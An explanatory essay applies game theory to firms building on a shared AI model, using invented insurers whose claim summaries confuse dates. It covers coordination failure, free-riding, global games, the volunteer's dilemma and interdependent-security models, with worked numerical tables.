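# When firms share an AI model, does each check its output too little?

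## Firms that build on one model, and what they can check

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that many firms build products and processes on. The provider is the company that trains the model and sells or releases access to it, and a deployer is a firm that uses it in its own product or operations. Deployers of the same model inherit its errors, and each decides how much to spend on finding them. Together they might check too little, perhaps because they expect each other to skip the work, because they expect each other to do it, or for a reason unrelated to other firms.

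Some providers publish the whole model, some sell deployers restricted access through a programming interface, and some form exclusive partnerships, according to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025). Competing products can be built on the same model. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) gives the example of Harvey and Thomson Reuters, which sell rival legal assistants and both fine-tune OpenAI's models, training them further on their own legal data. The people who use a system know best how a failure would harm them, but they may never hear of limitations that somebody found earlier in the supply chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) concludes that no single actor sees how the whole system works.

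EIOPA (2026), the European Union's authority for insurance and pensions, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that nearly two-thirds use generative AI, mostly in trials and with heavy reliance on outside suppliers. The insurers named inaccurate output as their top risk. The law firm DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026) reports that 27% use pre-trained models as they come, 38% supply the model with their own documents when they ask it a question, and 21% fine-tune, which is the only one of the three approaches that changes the model itself.

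None of this shows that all insurers share one model. Sellers (2026), in *The AI model insurers keep signing deals with*, noted a series of announcements favouring Anthropic's Claude, including a broker's decision to give it to more than 20,000 employees, but found that US insurers in practice use a mix of several vendors' models. Travelers, a large US insurer, built its own language model (Insurance Journal, *Travelers Builds Insurance-Specific LLM*, 2026). The following example therefore assumes more sharing than the industry as a whole has.

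Three invented insurers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, buy access to the same model and use it to summarise claims. A claim file may hold a form, some emails, a loss adjuster's report and the transcript of a phone call. The model reduces the file to half a page, and a claims handler decides from that summary whether to pay. In long files, the model sometimes confuses the date of the damage with the date the customer reported it. As a result, the insurer pays some claims for damage outside the period of cover and refuses some valid ones. All three insurers have this fault because they use the same model. An error that appears at several deployers for this reason is called a common-cause error.

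The EU's AI Act would classify these firms differently. Under its definitions, which are on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a firm that builds a system on another company's model and puts it into service under its own name is a provider of the system, even if it isn't the provider of the model. Alder could therefore be both a provider and a deployer. The label doesn't change the economics, since Alder still depends on a model that another company trained.

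### Four ways to check a summary

Alder can test the model before any handler relies on it by running a few hundred closed claims through it and having experienced staff compare the summaries with the files. Aviva (2025) announced similar testing for a tool that summarizes doctors' reports, some over 90 pages long, for staff who assess life insurance applications. The testing lasted eighteen months and included 1,000 cases in an active test phase. The tool is used in underwriting rather than claims, and the announcement gives no error rates. Such a test takes staff time and months of delay, but the insurer and its customers get most of the benefit. Birch and Cedar gain nothing from Alder's test unless Alder shares what it found.

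A handler can also review each summary. Aviva's underwriters do this and make the final decision, but a person who reads only a summary has little chance of noticing a wrong date in it. The handler would have to go back to the file for every claim, which would use up some of the time that Alder bought the tool to save. Each check helps only one insurer and one customer get one decision right. Software could reread the files with less staff time, but Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, reports a warning from economists that two AI systems with the same assumptions can reinforce the same errors, so a second copy of Alder's model might well get the same date wrong.

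Monitoring begins once the tool is running. Alder stores prompts and outputs, samples them, tracks complaints and reopened claims, and looks for patterns. *Generative AI EU Market Survey* (Mitton and Smith, 2026) lists logging and consistency checks among the key parts of European insurers' efforts. Monitoring can catch faults that no test before launch could, such as one introduced when the provider updates the model. Alder pays for the monitoring and gets the benefit, at least at first, but its logs also contain the evidence that would convince anyone else of a fault.

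The provider is the obvious party to convince, but reporting a fault to it creates the largest gap between who does the work and who benefits. Alder has to reproduce the error, remove customers' details from the sample files and write a report. By then it may already have told its own handlers to look up every date by hand. If the provider corrects the model, it gets a better product, and Birch and Cedar get the correction without having done any of the work. If the provider does nothing, Alder's report helps nobody.

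*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) builds a similar asymmetry into a mathematical model with one provider and several competing firms. In its example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbots may give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. Extra safety training by the provider lowers the risk of such accidents at every agency, while extra training by one agency lowers it only at that agency. Accidents damage the agencies' reputations or bring them penalties, but in the basic version the provider suffers no direct loss. Safety training is different from checking, but Alder's tests and file reviews are like an agency's own training in that they protect only Alder, while a fault report that leads to a fix is more like the provider's training because it helps every firm.

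### When another firm's check matters

Sharing a fault does not by itself give any of the three insurers a reason to care what the others do. Suppose a test costs Alder €10,000 and finds the date fault. If finding it saves Alder €30,000 in claims it did not owe, Alder should test. If it saves only €6,000, Alder should not. Nothing Birch does changes the cost or the saving, so Alder's best choice stays the same even if the two firms' errors match file for file. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes the field as the study of how strategic interactions among rational players produce outcomes, and there is no such interaction here. One could write the situation down as a game, but each firm's best choice could still be worked out separately.

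A common-cause error can still worry a regulator, or a reinsurer that covers all three firms and has to pay on all of them at once. How often different firms' errors coincide has to be measured. The shared model is relevant to the strategic question because whatever Birch learns about the model is likely to be true of Alder's too. But there must still be some way for Birch's discovery to affect Alder's accounts.

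Economists call the effect of one firm's action on another firm's payoff a spillover. *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models* (Cooper and John, 1988) is about unemployment, but its definitions fit any group whose members affect one another. It distinguishes spillovers from strategic complementarities, which affect choices. If Birch's fault report saves Alder €3,000 whatever Alder does, that is only a spillover, because the saving doesn't change what Alder gains by testing. The two firms' choices are strategic complements if Birch's testing makes Alder's own test more valuable, and substitutes if it makes Alder's test less valuable.

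A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no firm gains by changing its own choice alone. "Nobody tests" is one if no insurer would do better by starting to test while the other two don't. Testing would save an insurer €6,000 and cost it €10,000, so none has a reason to start. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone in it, which is usually expressed in terms of Pareto dominance. One outcome Pareto-dominates another if it leaves some firms better off and none worse off. As long as only the firms are players, this comparison leaves out the customer whose claim was refused.

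### Three claims about too little checking

People who say that firms check AI too little may mean that firms check less than society would want, or less than the firms themselves would jointly choose, or that the firms are in one equilibrium when another would be better for all of them. Only the last is a coordination failure. The table illustrates each claim with a version of the insurers' problem. The test costs €10,000 in every version, and the figures show Alder's gain or loss, in thousands of euros, compared with nobody testing.

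| Situation | Others skip, Alder tests | Others skip, Alder skips | Others test, Alder tests | Others test, Alder skips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers bear most of the harm | −4 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Each firm's fault reports help the rest | −4 | 0 | +2 | +6 |
| A correct file needs a correct counterpart | −4 | 0 | +6 | 0 |

Where customers bear most of the harm, a test saves Alder €6,000 and saves customers with wrongly refused claims, say, another €20,000. The test would be worthwhile for society as a whole, but the insurers wouldn't sign even a binding agreement to test, because each of them loses €4,000 when all three do. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) make a similar claim about the whole economy in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They argue that as AI output gets cheap and human checking stays expensive, deploying unverified systems becomes "privately rational" while the hidden risk builds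 up for everybody else. They mention competitive pressure to deploy, but their main argument, that firms gain while the public bears the risk, would hold even in an industry with a single firm.

Now suppose the three insurers test on different kinds of claim (motor, home and travel) and report different faults. Each fix saves the firm that reported the fault €6,000 and each of the other two €3,000. If all three test, each comes out €2,000 ahead after the cost of testing. But Alder would come out €6,000 ahead if it stopped testing and still received the others' fixes, and Birch and Cedar have the same incentive. Testing by all three is therefore not an equilibrium, and the firms check less than they would jointly choose. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a promise to test means little unless somebody can enforce it.

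Cooper and John show that, in general, when players choose how much effort to make rather than whether to make any, an equilibrium with spillovers is inefficient because each player ignores its effect on the others. The inefficiency can be too much effort as well as too little. In Tsoy's model, a firm that makes its AI safer lowers its costs and takes sales from its rivals, so the spillover is negative and competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. Anyone who claims that deployers check less than they would jointly choose therefore has to show first that one firm's checking helps the others.

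The last row of the table covers the case where a firm's test is worth more when its rivals test too. Suppose the three insurers often settle collisions between one another's drivers, and a correct date shortens the dispute only if the other insurer's file also has the date right. Each rival that tests then adds €5,000 to the value of Alder's own test, which is worth €6,000 when Alder tests alone and €16,000 when all three test. There are two equilibria. In one, nobody tests, because a lone tester would lose €4,000. In the other, everybody tests and each firm gains €6,000, which it would give up if it stopped. All three firms prefer the equilibrium where everybody tests, but they can still be stuck in the one where nobody does.

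Cooper and John call this a coordination failure, in which an economy stays at a low level of activity "even though a better equilibrium exists". They prove that there can be more than one equilibrium in which everyone acts alike only if there is strategic complementarity, and that if spillovers are positive throughout, every player prefers the equilibrium with more activity. Complementarity alone does not guarantee a second equilibrium. Each firm's choice must also respond strongly enough to other firms' choices, which depends on what a check costs and what it earns.

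### Expecting others to skip, or to check

The left half of the table is the same in every row. It shows three insurers that run no tests, and a loss of €4,000 for any one of them that starts testing alone. An outsider who finds only these facts cannot tell which problem the insurers have.

Firms can also skip testing for the opposite reason. Suppose there is one fault, one report is enough for the provider to fix it for everyone, and the fix is worth €16,000 to each insurer. An insurer that tests alone now gains €6,000 after the cost of testing. But Alder would keep the whole €16,000 if Birch did the work, so Alder skips because it expects Birch to check. This is free-riding, since Birch's check would serve Alder as well as its own. In the collision story, Alder skips because it expects Birch to skip. Either belief can leave the model untested if all three firms hold it.

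The collision and free-riding stories differ in how Alder responds to news about testing. If Alder learns that Birch has started testing, then in the collision story Alder's own test is now worth €11,000, more than it costs, so Alder starts testing too. In the free-riding story, Alder keeps skipping the test because Birch is already testing. If Alder instead learns that nobody is testing, then in the collision story it still doesn't test, because this is what it expected. In the free-riding story, Alder was relying on a test that doesn't exist, and with €16,000 at stake it runs the test itself.

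Universal skipping is therefore less stable when the cause is free-riding, because it depends on firms guessing wrong about one another. Once they can see who tests, in equilibrium one insurer tests and two don't. If they can't see, and each tests at random just often enough to leave the others indifferent, all three still skip about half the time with these numbers. In a coordination failure, each insurer correctly expects the others to skip, so better information about current behaviour would not change what they do. Where customers bear most of the harm, or where each firm's reports help the rest by a fixed amount, neither piece of news should change Alder's decision, since its own test loses €4,000 whatever Birch and Cedar do.

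## Coordination games: when no firm checks because no other does

In the collision story, each rival that tests adds €5,000 to the value of Alder's own test. If it added only €1,000, the insurers' choices would still be strategic complements, but Alder's test would be worth at most €8,000 even if both rivals tested, which is less than its €10,000 cost. In the only equilibrium, nobody would test, and the three firms would have no reason to regret it. Cooper and John worked out how strong the complementarity has to be for a second equilibrium to exist.

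### How strongly firms must respond to one another

In Cooper and John's game, identical players each choose a level of effort between zero and some maximum. Here, effort can represent the hours a week that a firm spends on checking. V(eᵢ, e) is the payoff of a firm that spends eᵢ hours when every other firm spends e hours. Spillovers are positive if V rises with e (V₂ > 0, in calculus notation). The cross-derivative V₁₂ measures how the return to an extra hour of the firm's own checking changes with e. The choices are strategic complements if V₁₂ is positive and strategic substitutes if it is negative.

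Cooper and John also assume diminishing returns to a firm's own effort (V₁₁ < 0), which gives each firm a single best number of hours for every value of e. The reaction function shows how this number changes with e, and its slope is −V₁₂/V₁₁. A slope of one half means a firm adds half an hour when every other firm adds an hour.

At a symmetric equilibrium, a firm's best reply to the others checking at level e is also e, so its reaction function crosses the 45-degree line there. A flat or falling curve can cross that line only once, so several symmetric equilibria require complementarity (Proposition 1). But a rising curve may also cross only once. Cooper and John assume that a firm would do some checking if no other firm did any, and less than the maximum if all the others did the maximum, so the curve starts above the line and ends below it. To cross more than once, it must climb back through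 the line, which requires a slope of at least one somewhere. Over some range, then, a firm must respond to an extra hour of checking by the others with at least an extra hour of its own. A slope above one at an equilibrium guarantees several equilibria, but a slope that steep elsewhere on the curve does not.

Angeletos (2004), in *Complementarities and Coordination*, calls complementarity weak if the slope of the best reply is always below one and strong if it exceeds one over some range. Weak complementarity is easy to mistake for a coordination failure. Suppose a firm's payoff is 12eᵢ + eᵢe/4 − eᵢ²/2, where eᵢ is the hours it spends checking and e is the hours each other firm spends. Its best reply is 12 + e/4 hours, so it checks for 12 hours if the others do nothing and adds a quarter of an hour for each hour they check. The only equilibrium is at 16 hours, where each firm's payoff is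 128. Each would get 144 if they all checked for 24 hours, but a firm whose rivals check for 24 hours does best by checking for only 18.

These firms check too little by their own standards, and their choices are complements, but they have no better equilibrium to move to. An agreement to check for 24 hours would need enforcement, as in a prisoner's dilemma. The inefficiency comes from the spillovers alone (Proposition 2), and because they are positive, some coordinated increase in effort would make everyone better off (Proposition 3). Weak complementarity adds a multiplier. If a better testing tool led each firm to check for three more hours at any level of its rivals' effort, the equilibrium would rise by four hours, from 16 to 20, because each firm would also respond to the others' increase.

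When spillovers are positive, every firm prefers the higher of two equilibria (Proposition 4). If the firms move up from the lower equilibrium in small steps, each choosing its best reply at every step, then every firm's payoff rises throughout. The small change in a firm's own hours hardly affects its payoff, because it is already at its best choice, while the increase in the others' hours helps it.

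### Checks that a firm either runs or skips

These results assume that firms can vary their effort smoothly. Testing before launch is closer to a yes-or-no decision, where a firm's response jumps and has no useful slope. The theory of supermodular games covers such decisions. Topkis introduced these games in 1979, Vives showed their importance for industrial economics, and Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, extended the theory to many other settings. When each player makes a single choice, the main requirements are that the choices can be ordered from low to high, such as "skip" and "check", and that a player's gain from moving up does not shrink when the others move up.

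Every such game has a highest and a lowest equilibrium. We can find the highest by starting with every firm checking and letting each reconsider. Some may stop, which lowers the other firms' gain from checking, so more may stop. No firm that has stopped has a reason to start again, so the process ends at the highest equilibrium. Starting with no firm checking leads up to the lowest equilibrium in the same way. Milgrom and Roberts prove that many kinds of learning, including some in which players react crudely to what others did recently, also end up somewhere between these two equilibria. With positive spillovers, the highest equilibrium is still the best for every player and the lowest is the worst.

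Milgrom and Roberts point out that the theorem rules nothing out when its two equilibria lie at the ends of the range, with no firm checking at one and every firm checking at the other. Vives and Vravosinos (2024), in *Strategic complementarity in games*, add that complementarity has little predictive power without further assumptions about the game. Complementarity can also vary within one industry. They cite research on Belgian manufacturers that found strong complementarity in the prices of large firms and none in those of small ones.

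One result in their survey is that every equilibrium is symmetric if the players are identical, each has a single choice to make, and their choices are strict complements. If an outsider sees a lasting pattern in which a few firms check and most do not, that is a sign that the firms' choices are not strict complements, or that the firms differ in what a check costs them or how much they gain from it.

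### A cheap check that nobody runs

Suppose that fifty firms use the same model and that each expects to lose 100 if nobody checks it. A check costs 5. A firm that checks alone reduces its own loss by 4, and this reduction, before subtracting the cost of the check, is its solo benefit. Other firms' checks reduce a firm's loss even if it skips its own check, and they also increase the amount its own check would save. If s is the share of the other firms that check, a firm that skips loses 100 − 50s, and a check saves it 4 + 36s. As s rises from 0 to 1, the loss from skipping falls from 100 to 50 and the saving from a check rises from 4 to 40.

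| Share of other firms that check | Payoff from skipping | Saving from a check | Payoff from checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −100 | 4 | −101 |
| 1 in 36 | −98.6 | 5 | −98.6 |
| Half | −75 | 22 | −58 |
| All | −50 | 40 | −15 |

If no firm checks, each gets a payoff of −100, and a firm that started checking alone would get −101, so none starts. If every firm checks, each gets −15, and none stops because its payoff would fall to −50. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria. The first is a low-checking equilibrium, meaning one in which all or nearly all firms skip checks. Each firm is 85 worse off there than if all checked, and firms stay there only because one that checked alone would lose 1.

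That is not much, so the low-checking equilibrium is fragile. A firm breaks even on a check when 4 + 36s = 5, where s is the share of other firms that check. This share is 1 in 36, or about 3%. With 49 other firms, one checker is not quite enough and two are. If a regulator made two of the fifty firms check, or if two of them had larger solo benefits than the rest, the other 48 would gain by following once they knew. The game also has an equilibrium in which every firm checks at random with a probability of 1 in 36, but it is more a tipping point than a stable outcome. Vives and Vravosinos cite a proof that in strictly supermodular games a broad class of learning processes moves away from such mixed equilibria.

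Now raise the solo benefit from 4 to 6 and leave the other figures alone. A lone checker gets −99, which is better than −100. Checking pays whatever the others do, and the low-checking equilibrium disappears. A cut in the cost from 5 to 3 would have the same effect. With the original savings, both equilibria exist at any cost between 4 and 40, so a check can be cheap compared with the harm it prevents and still too expensive for a firm to start alone. What matters for the low-checking equilibrium is the cost relative to the solo benefit. (Where one firm's failure can spread to another, the solo benefit itself depends on how likely that is.)

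### What a firm expects when it cannot see the others

Firms may not end up in a bad equilibrium just because one exists, but they won't necessarily choose the equilibrium they all prefer either. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, illustrate this with a bet. You win $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and lose $90,000 if the stranger declines. You would both be better off if you both accepted, but Van Damme and Carlsson suspect that many people would hesitate even after talking it over. The stag hunt, which goes back to Rousseau, has the same structure. Hunters can catch a stag if they work together, or each can settle for catching a hare alone.

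Harsanyi and Selten proposed risk dominance, a criterion that accounts for this hesitation. For two players, it favours the equilibrium from which a player loses more by deviating alone. In a two-firm version of the checking game, a firm that skips while the other checks loses 35 (it gets −50 instead of −15). A firm that checks while the other skips loses 1. The equilibrium in which both check is therefore risk-dominant by a wide margin. In a symmetric game, the criterion is equivalent to choosing the best reply to a firm that is equally likely to check or skip. Checking then has an expected payoff of −58 and skipping −75.

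*Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) derived the same choice without assuming that a rational firm treats the other's decision as a coin toss, which may seem arbitrary. In a global game, each player has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the payoffs. The paper showed that in games with two players and two choices, as the inaccuracy shrinks towards zero, the players must choose the risk-dominant equilibrium.

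The argument also applies to the fifty firms. Suppose each has a good but imperfect estimate of what a check costs, and none can rule out in advance that the cost is below 4, where checking is worthwhile even for a lone firm, or above 40, where it never is. A firm whose estimate is just under 40 would check only if it expected nearly all the others to check. But about half of them probably have higher estimates, and any with estimates above 40 will skip, so this firm skips too. Firms with slightly lower estimates can work this out and skip for the same reason, which gives firms with still lower estimates a reason to skip. The same reasoning applies upwards from 4. A firm whose estimate is just above 4 knows that some others have estimates below 4 and will check regardless, so it checks too.

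The two chains of reasoning meet at the estimate where a firm is indifferent. A firm with exactly that estimate considers itself equally likely to hold any rank among the fifty, so any number of other checkers from 0 to 49 is equally likely. On average half of the others check, and the expected saving is 4 + 18 = 22. Firms therefore check if they think the cost is below 22 and skip if they think it is above, which means they check when the cost is 5.

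Firms can reach that answer without going through all these steps. In *Global Games*, Morris and Shin (2000) show that in a large class of games with very many players, a firm makes the same choice if it considers every possible share of other firms that might act equally likely, and picks its best reply. They call such beliefs Laplacian, after Laplace, who recommended equal probabilities when there is no reason to think one outcome more likely than another. The shortcut gives a narrower result in the collision story. Alder's test is worth €6,000, €11,000 or €16,000, depending on how many rivals test. The average is €11,000, and the test costs €10,000.

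This method does not always select the better equilibrium. If a check cost 30 instead of 5, each of the fifty firms would get −40 if all checked and −100 if none did. But the expected saving from a check would still be 22, less than its cost, so the firms would skip it. Firms that can't see one another may therefore end up in a low-checking equilibrium when checks are moderately expensive. When checks are cheap and the saving grows steadily with the number of checkers, the theory gives little reason to expect that outcome.

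That conclusion depends on firms not knowing what the others do. *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* describes the objection that, in most economic settings where coordination matters, the players' own dealings generate public information they could use to coordinate. Morris and Shin themselves find that a single equilibrium is assured only if private information is precise enough compared with public information. In a trade where everybody knows that nobody tests, a firm has no reason to treat every possible number of checking firms as equally likely, and both equilibria are possible again. A regulator's statements can also change firms' beliefs about how many others check. Edmond (2018), in *Non-Laplacian beliefs in a global game with noisy signaling*, adds to a standard global game an informed policy-maker who sends noisy signals, and finds that the players' beliefs then depart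 sharply from equal probabilities.

The firms could also talk to each other, but whether that helps depends partly on what a firm that skips its own check gains from the others' checks. Morris and Shin look at two players who can tell each other what they have observed before deciding whether to invest. If a player gains from the other's investment even when it doesn't invest, it wants to encourage the other in any case, so the two cannot rely on honest reports to reach the efficient outcome. The fifty firms have this problem, because a firm that skips loses only 50 if all the others check. In the collision story, however, an insurer that skips its own test gains nothing from its rivals' tests, so Alder has no reason to persuade Birch to test unless Alder plans to test too.

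### When one missing check spoils the result

The result in the example depends heavily on the saving growing steadily. Suppose instead that fifty insurers feed their AI-written claim summaries into a joint register, and that a single unchecked source makes the register useless. Each insurer gains 100 if all fifty check and nothing otherwise, and a check still costs 5. This is a weakest-link game. Cooper and John discuss a related game in which output depends on the lowest effort any player makes, so each player's best reply is to match the others, and every common level of effort up to some limit is an equilibrium.

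In the register game too, all insurers checking and none checking are both equilibria. Each insurer is 95 better off if all check than if none do, compared with 85 in the earlier example. But a check is worth something only if all 49 other insurers also check. An insurer that treats every number of other checkers from 0 to 49 as equally likely gives that a 1 in 50 chance. Its expected gain from checking is then 2, so it skips the check, which costs 5. Van Damme and Carlsson's result for games with more than two players leads to the same choice. In their hunting version, a hunter gives up on the stag if he thinks that somebody may think that somebody else may think, and so on, that some hunter will go after a hare.

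In general, the expected gain is 100 divided by the number of firms, so an insurer would run the check if there were 19 firms or fewer. It would also run the check if the register could work with a few firms absent. If only insurers that check can use the register, and it works as long as at least 48 of the fifty take part, then an insurer that checks gets a working register in three of the fifty equally likely cases. Its expected gain is then 6, just enough to cover the cost. This kind of low-checking equilibrium is hard to leave when every firm's check is needed, but much easier to leave when two firms can be absent.

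A larger group can make joint action easier. De Sinopoli, Ferraris and Meroni (2026), in *Group size as selection device*, study people who must decide whether to join an online platform without knowing how many others might join. In their example, staying out is worth 0.6, and joining is worth 1 if at least one other person joins and 0 otherwise. One person in seven always joins and one in seven never does. If the expected number of people is below about 1.1, the rest stay out; if it is above about 6.4, they join; in between, both outcomes are equilibria. When people are also slightly unsure of the expected number itself, there is only one equilibrium, in which they join if that number is large enough. Unlike the register, the platform needs a fixed number of people, however many there are in total. Similarly, if a provider investigated a fault once five deployers had reported it, a larger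 group of deployers would help.

The prediction that insurers skip the check in the register game is also less certain than the calculation suggests, because methods of selecting an equilibrium disagree about this game. Van Damme and Carlsson show that several methods agree when there are two players but generally differ when there are more. Under Harsanyi and Selten's version of risk dominance for larger groups, an insurer with these figures would instead expect each of the other 49 to check with a probability of 95%, independently of one another. The probability that all of them check is then about 8%, so the expected gain is 8 rather than 2, and the insurer checks.

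The source of the firms' uncertainty also matters. In global games, firms have similar but slightly different information about something they share. Van Damme and Carlsson compare this with a case in which each player has a small, independent chance of finding that joint action no longer suits it. Suppose each insurer has a 1% chance of being unable to check because its staff are busy. If all intend to check, the other 49 all do so 61% of the time, so an expected gain of 61 easily covers the cost, and the equilibrium with checking survives alongside the one without it. Van Damme and Carlsson think the context must determine which kind of uncertainty to assume. Firms that deploy the same model probably face both, since they share doubts about how the model behaves but not about whether their own staff have time. Laboratory evidence is therefore more useful here than another rule for selecting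 an equilibrium.

### When one check serves everyone

In the free-riding story, one report is enough for the provider to fix a fault for everyone, which is the opposite extreme from the register. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analysed the general problem of a shared good that a single volunteer can supply at its own cost. It connected this problem with the "diffusion of responsibility" that the psychologists Darley and Latané described in 1968, in which people who could help leave it to one another.

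There are again fifty firms. Each loses 100 if nobody checks, and a check costs 5. A firm saves 95 by checking if nobody else does, but wastes 5 if another firm also checks. The choices are therefore strategic substitutes, and no firm has a choice that is best whatever the others do. The game has fifty equilibria in which exactly one firm checks. All of them are efficient because a single check protects every firm, so the firms disagree only about which of them should do it.

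One of Milgrom and Roberts's examples involves a similar disagreement. Two oil companies may drill exploratory wells, and if one drills early, the other gains by waiting for the result. The best equilibrium for one company is the worst for the other. A deployer that waits for a rival to try out a new model first is in much the same position as the company that waits. Unlike the firms in the register game, these firms have conflicting interests in which equilibrium they reach.

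Suppose the firms have no way to agree on who checks, and that each checks at random with the same probability p. In equilibrium each must be indifferent between checking and skipping, since otherwise it would not leave the decision to chance. A firm that checks pays 5 and suffers no loss. A firm that skips loses 100 if none of the other 49 checks, which happens with probability (1 − p)⁴⁹. Indifference therefore requires

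100 × (1 − p)⁴⁹ = 5.

So (1 − p)⁴⁹ is 0.05, 1 − p is about 0.941, and each firm checks with probability of about 5.9%. The probability that all fifty skip the check is 0.05 × 0.941, or about 4.7%. On average, about three firms check.

The same equation gives the results for smaller groups:

| Number of firms | Probability that a given firm checks | Average number of checkers | Probability that nobody checks |
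|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 1.9 | 0.25% |
| 3 | 78% | 2.3 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 28% | 2.8 | 3.6% |
| 50 | 5.9% | 3.0 | 4.7% |

*Let George Do It* notes that one person's effort can serve a group of any size, which should favour large groups, but that each member of a large group is more tempted to leave the job to somebody else. It quotes the economist Mancur Olson's claim that the larger a group is, the further it falls short of the best supply of a collective good and the less likely it is to obtain even a minimal amount. In the table, the risk that nobody checks does rise with the number of firms, but it never exceeds 5%, the ratio of the cost of a check to the loss it prevents. When that ratio is low, free-riding leaves only a small chance that nobody checks, however many firms share the model.

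According to Diekmann's abstract, the mixed equilibrium yields very low payoffs. With these figures, each of the fifty firms expects to lose 5, as much as if it had run the check itself. Together they lose 250 on average, when a single check would have cost 5. About 15 of the 250 is spending on checks, and the rest comes from the 4.7% of cases in which every firm skips the check. If the firms still had to act at random but could agree on the probability of checking, the best choice would be about 13%. All fifty would then skip the check in less than one case in a thousand, and the total expected cost would fall to about 37.

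So free-riding firms do check too little, but the share of firms that check is a poor measure of the shortfall. It is 6% in the mixed equilibrium, 13% under the best common probability, and 2% in the efficient equilibria, where only one firm in fifty checks. Even in the mixed equilibrium, two or more firms check about 80% of the time, and all but one of their checks are wasted. If a survey found that three firms in fifty check a shared model, the meaning would depend on the game. In the volunteer's dilemma, three is the average number in the mixed equilibrium and more than enough to find the fault. In the example with steadily growing savings, two checkers would be enough to make checking worthwhile for the other firms, so more should start once they knew that three were checking. In the register game, the three firms would each be spending 5 for nothing.

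## Interdependent risk: how cheap a check must be

A low-checking equilibrium can exist only if a check costs more than its solo benefit, and the examples so far assumed a figure for that benefit. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) derived it from the risk that one firm's failure spreads to another. Each airline in the model decides whether to screen the bags its own passengers check in. Airlines also take on bags from connecting flights, usually without screening them again. *Game Theory and Interdependencies* (Heal and Kunreuther) describes how a bomb reached Pan Am flight 103 this way in 1988. Terrorists checked the bag in with another airline in Malta. It changed planes at Frankfurt and Heathrow, and nobody inspected it at either airport.

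### Two airlines

An airline that doesn't screen bags has a probability p of losing one of its own planes to a bomb in one of them, and a probability q of passing on a bomb that destroys one of the other airline's planes. Screening removes both dangers, but the airline is still exposed to bombs from the other airline. Losing a plane costs L, and screening costs c. Kunreuther and Heal's example sets p = 0.1, q = 0.2, L = 1,000 and c = 95. The probabilities are far higher than any real airline's, to keep the arithmetic simple. The table shows one airline's payoff.

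| | Other airline screens | Other airline does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| This airline screens | −95 | −295 |
| This airline does not screen | −100 | −280 |

An airline that screens alone pays 95 and still expects to lose 200 to bombs from the other airline's bags. If neither screens, each expects to lose 100 through its own bags. In the 90% of cases where its own bags cause no loss, it also expects to lose 200 through the other's bags, so its total expected loss is 100 + 0.9 × 200 = 280.

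There are two equilibria, one in which both airlines screen and one in which neither does. If both screen, an airline that stopped would save 95 but add 100 to its expected loss. If neither screens, an airline that started would pay 95 to cut its expected loss by only 80, from 280 to 200. Each airline is 185 worse off when neither screens than when both do.

In general, screening saves an airline pL if the other airline screens and pL(1 − q) if it doesn't. Here these amounts are 100 and 80. If screening costs less than 80, it is worthwhile whatever the other airline does, and the bad equilibrium, in which neither airline screens, disappears. If it costs more than 100, it is never worthwhile. Both equilibria exist only when the cost is between 80 and 100. (The 2002 working paper reverses the two limits in this last condition.) In that range, the equal-probability rule from global games favours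 screening up to a cost of 90, the average of the two savings. At a cost of 95, it favours the bad equilibrium.

If screening costs between 100 and 280, the airlines face a prisoner's dilemma rather than a coordination problem. Each would be better off if both screened, but each would gain by stopping. With these figures, the range of costs that creates a prisoner's dilemma is nine times as wide as the range that creates a coordination problem. So if two such airlines don't screen, they may well have no better equilibrium to move to.

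### More firms, and failures that spread further

An airline's own screening is useful only if no other airline's bomb would have destroyed the plane anyway. The solo benefit is therefore pL multiplied by the chance of escaping everyone else's bombs. Kunreuther and Heal assume that a dangerous bag is equally likely to go to any of the other n − 1 airlines, so each of them receives it with probability q/(n − 1). The chance of escaping all of them is

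[1 − q/(n − 1)]ⁿ⁻¹.

With ten airlines this is 81.7%, so the solo benefit is 81.7. (The working paper prints 81.6 and 81.4, and gives the expected harm from the other nine as about 18, but the formula gives 183.) As the number of airlines grows, the solo benefit levels off at 81.9. Even if every unscreened airline were certain to pass on a bomb, the benefit would level off at about 37, so a cheap enough check would still be worth its cost.

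A computer network is different because one infected machine can infect all the others, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Each unprotected computer exposes every other to the full probability q of infection, so the chance of avoiding infection from all n − 1 others is (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹. The next table uses the airline figures for both cases.

| Number of firms | Solo benefit, airlines | Solo benefit, network | Chance that others infect a lone protected computer |
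|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 20% |
| 5 | 81.5 | 41.0 | 59% |
| 10 | 81.7 | 13.4 | 87% |
| 50 | 81.8 | 0.002 | 99.998% |

Protection still saves 100 if all the other computers have it, so with fifty firms the two equilibria exist together at almost any cost below 100. Kunreuther and Heal claim in their Proposition 3 that, where one member can contaminate all the rest, protection with a positive cost "can never be a dominant strategy", meaning one that is best whatever others do. That is true only in the limit, as the number of firms grows to infinity. With ten firms, protection that costs 10 is worthwhile even for a firm that acts alone.

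In a revised version from December 2002, Kunreuther and Heal say that the result holds "in the limit". They add that a computer must catch a virus before it can pass it on, so q cannot exceed p in a network. The figures above don't meet this condition. With the revised version's p = 0.2 and q = 0.1, protection saves a firm 200 if all the others are protected. A firm that protects itself alone saves 77.5 with ten firms and 1.1 with fifty, so the saving still falls toward zero, but more slowly than with the figures above.

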